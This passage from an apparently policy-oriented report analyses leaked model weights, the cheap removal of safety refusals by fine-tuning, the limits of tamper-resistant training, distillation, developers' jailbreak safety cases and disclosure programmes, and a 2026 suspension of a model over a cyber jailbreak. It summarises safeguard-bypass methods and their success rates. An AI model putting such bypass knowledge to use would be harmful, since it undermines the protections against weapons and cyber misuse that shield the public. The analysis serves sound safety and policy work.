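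Meta sent some sites takedown requests under US copyright law but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the company had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Within days, llama.cpp had also made the model easy for many other people to use.

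### The Mistral leak of January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Researchers began to suspect that the model came from the French company Mistral, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed this on 31 January in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

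The leaked copy was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early tests mostly found it equal to or better than Mixtral, the company's strongest open model at the time. Someone soon published an uncompressed version, which is easier to train further but doesn't restore the detail lost in compression.

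Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and Mistral didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. That was a reasonable response to the leak of an old model from a company that often published its weights, but we can infer little from it about how a developer would respond to the leak of a model that could carry out cyberattacks. Mensch knew the source within about three days, though it's unclear from his statement whether the watermark led him to it.

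In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. Stealing weights from a developer's own servers is much harder, but stolen weights can spread just as fast once someone publishes them.

### How cheaply refusals can be removed

Open-weight models are the best available stand-in for leaked ones, because researchers can legally alter them and publish the results. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), FAR.AI reported removing the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1, then a leading open-weight model, while preserving the quality of its answers.

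The broadest test is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, including further training on harmful examples, and tried up to 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. A separate AI system scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, by how fully and convincingly they complied. The researchers counted only settings that cut a model's score on a broad exam by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some altered models complied with almost everything but had lost most of their ability, so they would be of little use to an attacker.

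Even with the limit, the strongest attack on each model scored above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger ones were no safer. Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 after training on only 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Training for harmless purposes also weakened refusals, so someone who adapts a leaked model for legitimate work may accidentally make it more dangerous.

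In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs and found that refusals were harder to remove from the newer model in some pairs but not in others.

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that removing refusals from the largest models is not certain to work and can degrade their performance. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from small models, since a frontier model may have had far more safety training than any model Hossain and colleagues tested. But the DeepSeek result suggests that size alone offers little protection.

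The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards themselves. After a public leak, most of them wouldn't need to, because one skilled person could remove the safeguards and everyone else could download the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards.

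Some experts think the focus on weights is misplaced. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that developers also sell fine-tuning, a service that trains a closed model further on a customer's examples. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise its safety training. Safety training can therefore be compromised without access to the weights. But a developer can screen the examples customers submit or withdraw the service, and neither option is available once the weights have leaked.

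### How far tamper-resistant training has come

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals survive such changes. In one common approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. If this worked well, it would protect both stolen and published models, since the defence would be part of the weights.

Methods for making models resist tampering don't work well so far. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, one of the best-known, TAR, reduced the worst-case score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.12. But it also cut the model's exam score from about 45% to 18%, a loss few developers would accept. Six other methods mostly made little difference or damaged the model without preventing the attack.

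The defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with only 2% harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, a method called Booster lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of the two defences tuned this way still scored at least 0.82. Tamper resistance may therefore stop accidental damage or a low-effort attack, but not a persistent attacker.

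Attackers can also bypass defences against further training by using attacks that involve no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested such attacks on two of these defences, TAR and the newer SEAM. The attacks succeeded 16% to 97% of the time, compared with less than 10% under the defences alone. A new defence lowered these rates but didn't restore the original level of safety.

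Developers have had little reason to adopt these methods. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 without tamper-resistant safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). A developer that never intends to publish its weights has even less reason to accept a loss of capability.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the evidence for filtering more promising, though it describes protections for open-weight models as immature overall. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and one in which it failed on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes a whole scientific domain from the data.

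Finding a software flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding one to repair, so a developer that wants a strong coding model can't filter out most of what makes it useful for cyberattacks.

### What slows the spread

Hardware is the most obvious limit. LLaMA spread to laptops because its smaller versions fitted on them, but a frontier model is far larger. The 1.8-trillion-parameter model in the earlier theft example takes up 3.6 terabytes, or 900 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Holding the 4-bit version in memory would take 12 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $8,000 each, the price Willison gave in 2023, the processors would cost about $96,000, plus the rest of the equipment. Most hobbyists couldn't afford this, but a criminal group could buy or rent the machines.

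A thief also needs software that fits the model's design. Mistral's leaked model was based on Llama 2, so people could run it with existing tools. A frontier developer may use an unpublished design and software written for its own data centres. Someone who had stolen only the weights would have to work out the design, which might take skilled engineers weeks or months. An insider could shorten this by taking the code as well.

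Many thieves would also prefer secrecy. A criminal who could use a stolen model to find software flaws would lose that advantage by publishing it, since rivals could find the same flaws and software companies could use the model to fix them. Publishing it would also give the developer a copy to check for watermarks. The people most likely to publish a model are those who want attention or believe that everyone should have it.

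Legal pressure works mainly on well-known hosts. A takedown request can remove a model from Hugging Face, where most people would look first, but it can't remove copies from private computers or stop people sharing them by torrent. Licence terms do even less, because someone who has stolen a model is unlikely to respect them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that even Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use, which their licences prohibited.

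These obstacles matter less to a state. It would probably already have the hardware and engineers, and strong reasons to keep the theft secret. Far fewer people would use the model than after a public leak, but they would be skilled, well funded and patient. The developer might never find a copy to trace, and defenders would have no warning that someone could use the model without safeguards.

A state could also study the stolen model to improve its own, and that benefit might last even after newer models had overtaken the stolen one. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks were visible to everyone within hours or days, so they are a poor guide to theft by a state.

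A leak can also make the version the developer serves easier to jailbreak, because attackers can develop jailbreaks on the leaked copy without being monitored. Those jailbreaks would still have to get past the developer's classifiers.

### How long a leaked model stays ahead

A leaked model gives an attacker less advantage once anyone can download an equally capable one. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on an index that combines many benchmarks, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

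On cyberattacks, AISI found that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to figures quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. But *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private benchmarks, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, which may explain some of the difference.

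If open-weight models match a closed model L months after its release, and a thief obtains a working copy t months after release, the stolen copy is better than any publicly downloadable model for L − t months. If the thief gets it before release, t is negative and the advantage lasts longer than L months. The table shows the length of this advantage for Epoch's lag of four months and for a lag of eight months, in case public benchmarks understate the gap.

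| When the thief has the copy | Time ahead if L is 4 months | Time ahead if L is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 months | 10 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 8 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 5 months |
| After a 118-day theft that began on the day of release | A few days | About 4 months |

The last row uses the earlier example of a thief who hides uncompressed weights in text and images. With a four-month lag, the theft would take almost as long as the advantage lasts. If the thief could compress the weights 16-fold, the theft would take only a week. Slowing a theft can therefore remove most of its value even if the thief is never caught. Slowing it matters most when open-weight developers will soon match the model.

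The first row shows why leaks of unserved models are especially serious. The thief gets extra months when nobody else outside the developer has a comparable model, and defenders may not yet know what the model can do. Any time the thief spent working out the software or removing refusals would shorten the advantage in every row.

An average lag can also be misleading for a particular model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general capability index, matching what GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. A leaked copy of Fable 5 would have stayed ahead until an open model closed that nine-point gap, and we can't tell from the past lag how long that would take.

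The lag is also longer for some dangerous skills. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July and later published its weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and US government testing bodies examined how well the model could exploit software flaws.

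K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But on 41 tasks involving the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control over what the engine ran. The strongest closed models, tested without their usual safeguards, did so on an average of 20 of those tasks. This is only a rough measure of the gap because it comes from a single benchmark. Still, someone who wanted to attack browsers would probably have valued a leaked closed model for much longer than a general lag of four months implies.

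K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks. Once open-weight models catch up with a leaked model, the leak adds little to the existing danger because the same capability is already available to everyone.

### Distillation

Capability can also spread without anyone stealing weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider can distill a served model by sending it many questions and training on the answers, as someone tried with one of Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models.

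Someone who controls 1,000 accounts and collects 500 answers a day from each would have 15 million answers in a month. At about 4 kilobytes each, these would take up 60 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model's weights. The checks for hidden data described earlier would not detect this traffic, because it would consist entirely of genuine answers. The developer would have to notice the pattern of questions or the links between the accounts, as it does when it monitors for other misuse.

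A distilled copy is usually less complete than a stolen one. The outsider has to supply a capable model and pay to train it, and that model learns mainly what the answers contain. If the served model refuses to write working attacks, its answers will contain few examples of them. Safeguards against jailbreaks can therefore also limit which skills spread by distillation, though a developer that wanted those skills could train for them separately.

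The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why K3 lags so far behind on cyberattacks. This is plausible, but a weak test result can't show how Moonshot trained the model. Less computing power or less training on security tasks could produce the same gap.

If distillation helps open-weight developers keep up, blocking it would lengthen their lag. Defenders would have more time before everyone had a new capability, but a stolen copy of the weights would also stay valuable for longer.

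## Safeguards, disclosure and safety cases

Developers expect that someone will eventually jailbreak any model they release, so they have to decide how much of that risk to accept. The largest companies have published frameworks for this decision, under which they measure what a model can do without safeguards and add protection if it crosses a threshold. The standards for the safeguards are much vaguer than the thresholds, which are fairly specific.

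### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

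For biology and chemistry, OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore reach High but provide little uplift in the sense used here if an open-weight model already offers the same help.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Two other thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

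The version Anthropic published in February 2026 had no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and none of the changes that Anthropic (2026) listed up to May added one. The strong cyber safeguards on Fable 5, released in June, therefore seem to have been a separate decision.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Once the model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a control case, which relies on safeguards. Robustness to jailbreaks matters only for the control case, because an attacker gains little from jailbreaking a model that can't do anything dangerous.

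### How robust the safeguards have to be

OpenAI lists three arguments a developer can use to show that malicious users won't cause severe harm. The model may resist jailbreaks, so these users can't get dangerous help. Monitoring may catch them before they do too much damage. Or the developer may give access only to people it trusts. In the formula for λ, resistance to jailbreaks lowers q, bans lower n, and restricting access lowers both the number of users and the share who attack.

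The suggested evidence is also sensible, and includes how far red-teamers get with given resources, how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. But OpenAI sets no pass mark for any of these. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether they do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so they commit the company to little.

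Anthropic comes closer to a measurable standard. For models that cross its lower weapons threshold, it plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Attackers have already beaten that minimum level of protection with a broad jailbreak. It's also unclear which attacks the comparison should use. A new classifier might match the old one against 2025 attacks and still fail against 2026 attacks.

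For the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic makes a weaker commitment for its own models, promising protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, applied to a wider range of uses. It says it can't commit to the stricter standard on its own, because if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies could determine the pace of AI development.

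OpenAI similarly allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The allowance follows from the weakest-model argument and has the same limits.

Both companies' thresholds also depend on capability, so a model can become less robust without crossing one. OpenAI's examples of updates that need a new assessment include those with an unexpectedly large rise in capability. An update that left capability unchanged but made the model easier to jailbreak, as Franco's tests suggest happened with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, might not trigger a new assessment under a rule like this. OpenAI does promise to review safeguards when there is evidence that they aren't working, but that depends on someone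 finding the evidence.

### Weight security and internal use

A model can be dangerous before its developer deploys it. OpenAI therefore requires security controls while it develops a High model, and safeguards against misuse before it releases one. The controls include strict access limits, multi-factor logins, round-the-clock monitoring and approval by several people for changes to critical systems. They resemble good practice at any large technology company, and OpenAI doesn't link them to RAND's security levels.

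For its higher weapons threshold and for automated research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading cyber powers. This is a recommendation for the industry, not a promise.

Anthropic promises to maintain the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), but in May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to stop. Insiders are a particular risk for models that are not served to users. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic described measures that could still stop or expose many insiders. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval, and fake weights would act as bait for intruders.

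For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. This is demanding because internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products. In February 2026, Anthropic also committed to publishing reports every three to six months, which will cover any internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

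OpenAI's rules for internal use have already been tested. In its 2025 framework, the company said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It also said it would halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards. By 18 August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was still rewriting the framework at the time. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. It was therefore writing the rules for Critical models while developing one, which the framework was supposed to prevent.

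By November, the company had added more checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Models in training have no live internet access, and OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools. These measures are mainly meant to stop a model from acting on its own, but logs of internal use could also help expose a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen login.

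Companies are also less free to decide all this themselves than they once were. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### From red-team results to expected misuse

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could use safeguard tests to make a release decision. The claim in their safety case is that an assistant with its safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, T. This requires that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm, that the safeguards keep the added risk on that route below T, and that the developer keeps the safeguards in place.

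The developer first asks experts to write harmful requests that represent the steps on the route. In the red-team test described earlier, graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. An answer degraded by the jailbreak tax therefore gets only partial credit. The developer then combines the red-teamers' results to estimate how much time the safeguards add.

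The red-teamers need a strong incentive to succeed, so the developer pays them large sums for getting past the safeguards and doesn't hire anyone who holds shares in the company. The developer doesn't train its safeguards on their attacks, except through its usual process for fixing jailbreaks for everyone. Otherwise the safeguards might stop these testers but work much less well against other people.

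If the results are clear-cut, the developer may not need a mathematical model. When jailbreaking takes longer than the AI's answers would save, a novice would do better without it. In less obvious cases, the developer calculates how often novices would succeed. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which the safeguards triple the time a novice needs:

| Time a novice invests | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with an unguarded AI | Success with a guarded AI |
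|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 60 days | 30% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 120 days | 10% | 3% | 15% | 5% |

A novice with 60 days and a guarded AI does as well as one with 20 days and an unguarded AI. If novices made 100 attempts a year, they would succeed an average of 0.66 times with no AI, 5.1 times with an unguarded AI and 1.22 times with a guarded one. The guarded AI adds 0.56 successes a year, so a developer whose limit was one extra success a year could release it but not the unguarded one.

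Capability, robustness and adoption can each reverse that decision:

| Change to the example | Extra successes per year | Within the limit of one? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | Yes |
| A more capable model doubles every success rate with AI | 1.78 | No |
| Weaker safeguards only double the time needed | About 1.6 | No |
| Twice as many people attempt misuse | 1.12 | No |

The developer keeps testing after release, because the public may find attacks that the red team missed. Red-teamers may spend months on one search, look for techniques online and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a novice could. The developer fixes known jailbreaks every 24 hours. It updates the risk forecast with new results, and if the forecast is rising towards T, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

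Clymer and colleagues' one-month deadline is a placeholder. A developer would need to set its own deadline based on how long the harm takes to carry out and how fast the developer can respond. Clymer and colleagues also warn that very cautious assumptions can cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

### The weakest assumption

The safety case assumes that red-teamers are, on average, more skilled than individual novices. That is probably true, but it is the wrong comparison when attackers share techniques, because a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else has published.

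Suppose that each of 1,000 attackers independently has a 0.5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a week. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. A team of 20 red-teamers, each ten times as likely to succeed, has a 64% chance. The developer could therefore see its red team fail for a week and conclude that its safeguards add weeks of work, even though a jailbreak that takes minutes to copy is already spreading.

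Adoption makes this problem worse, because the number of attackers grows with the number of users while the red team stays the same size. The safety case's main defence is continuous monitoring of forums and black markets, which works best against techniques that spread publicly. Boko Haram's foreign trainers taught jailbreaking in private sessions, so a developer searching the web would not have found it.

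The claim about a single route to harm may also fail. Experts may be able to list the few routes to a biological weapon, but cyberattacks have many routes, and a skilled criminal group doesn't fit the definition of a novice. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy to get help with from the model, such as one that resembles ordinary programming. If red-teamers can't get help with that task, other people probably can't get help with harder ones. The large differences FAR.AI found between domains suggest that a developer should run this test separately for each domain.

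A developer could also reduce risk without making jailbreaks harder, for example by helping software companies fix flaws before attackers can use them. In the model, this lowers an attack's chance of success or the damage it does if it succeeds. It is most useful where safeguards are weakest, since it still works after someone has found a universal jailbreak.

### Restricted release

When a developer can't make safeguards strong enough for hundreds of millions of users, it can offer the most dangerous functions to far fewer people. OpenAI did this with Astra's cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, so it needed stronger safeguards. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

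An approved tester doesn't need a jailbreak to use a function that others can't, so q is close to 1. The risk depends mainly on how many people have access and how many of them are dishonest. In the earlier example, one in 100,000 of the 100 million users attacked the model each month, and the chance of at least one jailbreak was 63%. If 1,000 approved people had unrestricted access and were just as likely to misuse it, the chance of misuse in a month would be about 1%, and vetting should lower it further.

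Outsiders might still get in through an approved person's account. At the one-in-10,000 monthly chance per person used earlier for leaks, outsiders would have about a 10% chance of getting in each month if 1,000 people had access. In this example, stolen or careless access is a bigger danger than dishonest testers. Outsiders reportedly used a contractor's login to get into Mythos Preview despite its restricted release. Identity checks alone can't prevent this, because the account belongs to someone who has already passed them.

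Restricted release also doesn't remove the need for robust public safeguards. If the public and the testers use the same underlying model, a universal cyber jailbreak of the public version would give the public much of the cyber capability reserved for testers. The restriction is more secure if the public version lacks that capability, but removing the capability could make the model worse at ordinary programming.

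OpenAI describes another option, gradual release, in which a developer gives access to a small group, watches for abuse and then adds more users. The developer can look for weaknesses while few people are able to exploit them, but a small, carefully chosen group may show little about how the wider public will behave. Limiting access also keeps the model from many defenders, including small organisations that developers have overlooked.

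### From a report to a fix

Developers usually learn of jailbreaks through their own monitoring or from outside researchers. These researchers may take part in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its monitoring uses faster classifiers to block requests in real time and more powerful ones to search stored conversations for jailbreaks that the faster ones missed.

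The developer then has to reproduce the jailbreak. This is harder than reproducing most software flaws, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and a 4% chance that 30 will. A developer that tries a reported jailbreak only a few times could wrongly dismiss it.

Staff then triage the jailbreak, deciding how serious it is and how urgently to fix it. They need to know how many other requests it works on, whether the answers are accurate and detailed enough to be dangerous, and how easily other people could copy it. An expert in weapons or hacking may have to check the answers, since an answer that sounds confident can be wrong.

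Developers often fix a jailbreak by updating a classifier. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic said it would quickly retrain its classifiers on a new technique and test them against both the new pattern and realistic uses. If it couldn't fix the problem immediately, it could reinforce the model's limits by changing its instructions, and could refer difficult cases to human reviewers.

A fix that blocks only the reported prompt is of little use if a small change of wording gets past it. The developer should retest with variations it didn't use in training, and with similar-looking harmless requests to check that the updated model doesn't refuse too many of them. By the 3/n rule described earlier, ruling out a jailbreak success rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes. Even then, the developer has shown only that the technique rarely works on the requests it tested.

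### Why some jailbreaks never reach the developer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often can't start this process. As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted into them and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

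Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google's app lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but has no place to explain the technique that produced it. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields, so a disclosure programme isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that the fixes take that long.

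The non-disclosure agreements can last indefinitely. Anthropic's forbids participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without permission. Temporary secrecy is reasonable because publishing a working technique before the fix would help attackers. But making it permanent mostly protects the company's reputation, and may stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

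Developers also judge the severity of reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish. They have reason to judge leniently, since admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that companies dispute severity, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee a fix. Fear of lawsuits may be another obstacle, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence.

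Both writers look for jailbreaks professionally, so they know the system well but also have an interest in better treatment for researchers. Their most specific complaints, such as that reporting programmes exclude jailbreaks, are easy to check. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether a company was wrong to dispute a finding's severity.

The same difficulty applies to a claim about GPT-5.6 Sol. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that someone found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks, but they don't describe the technique or its success rate. FAR.AI's own tests in July 2026 had found none, but those tests covered only static attacks, so both findings could be right. Without a published method or an account of a fix, the claim is weak evidence about how hard the model is to jailbreak.

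### Proposals for better disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept jailbreak reports all year, covering cyberattacks as well as weapons, and to publish their rules for judging severity. Non-disclosure agreements would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms once the jailbreak was fixed or a set period had passed. They could warn governments and other affected developers immediately. Researchers who thought the company had underrated a jailbreak could appeal to an independent expert.

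In the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, judge them by one standard and notify every affected developer at once. It would also pay researchers from a fund supported by the companies and publish how long each company took to fix problems. The organisation would be modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

This could work well for jailbreaks that affect several companies, and published repair times would provide a figure needed for the calculations above. But the organisation's collection of working jailbreaks would make it a valuable target. Also, a software update can remove a flaw completely, whereas a classifier update usually only lowers a jailbreak's success rate, so it would be harder to tell when a jailbreak is fixed and safe to publish.

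Researchers can sell jailbreaks elsewhere, so it matters how much developers pay for them. In its first test of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case have up to $30,000, so one of them could outbid that reward. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy jailbreaks from black markets whenever a novice could afford them. This would keep some jailbreaks from attackers, but a seller could sell the same technique twice, and regular purchases might encourage people to produce more.

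After the US government suspended Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, Anthropic opened a programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants can tell other affected developers, and can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. As of August 2026, Anthropic had no equivalent for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons, and its bounty programme for those still required secrecy. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

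The Frontier Model Forum has an arrangement for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this arrangement. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Researchers can use it when a developer has no reporting channel of its own, but developers can still choose whether to respond.

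## The Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreak severity

Even when a jailbreak report reaches the right people, they may disagree about how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic, and later the Frontier Model Forum, then proposed scales for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

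### From release to suspension

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June.

Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from CNAS, a Washington research institute. Prompts from Amazon's researchers had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

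On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS says the government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model.

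The government cited national security and said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. A report from a credible partner is good evidence that a bypass exists, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous it is. Albergotti's unnamed source said another reason was suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

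A ban based on nationality is poorly suited to the risk from a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the ban as written, American criminals could have kept using the model, while foreign security teams would have lost access.

The government had also not imposed export controls after an apparently broader jailbreak. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it. GPT-5.5 was weaker at cyberattacks than Anthropic's Mythos models, which may justify the different treatment. But without an agreed measure of severity, it was hard to say whether a narrow jailbreak of the stronger model was worse than a universal jailbreak of the weaker one.

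On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to add guardrails and classifiers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing.

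Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that it was still unclear how anyone would assess the next jailbreak.

### Which claims outsiders checked

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It said that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did not deny them this capability, since they could get it from a Chinese model.

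Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account:

| Claim | Who made it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| The technique got Fable 5 to find flaws and write one exploit demonstration | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and accepts it |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Apparently none in public |
| The technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models | Anthropic | Apparently none in public |
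| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | The government tested the new safeguards but published no figure |

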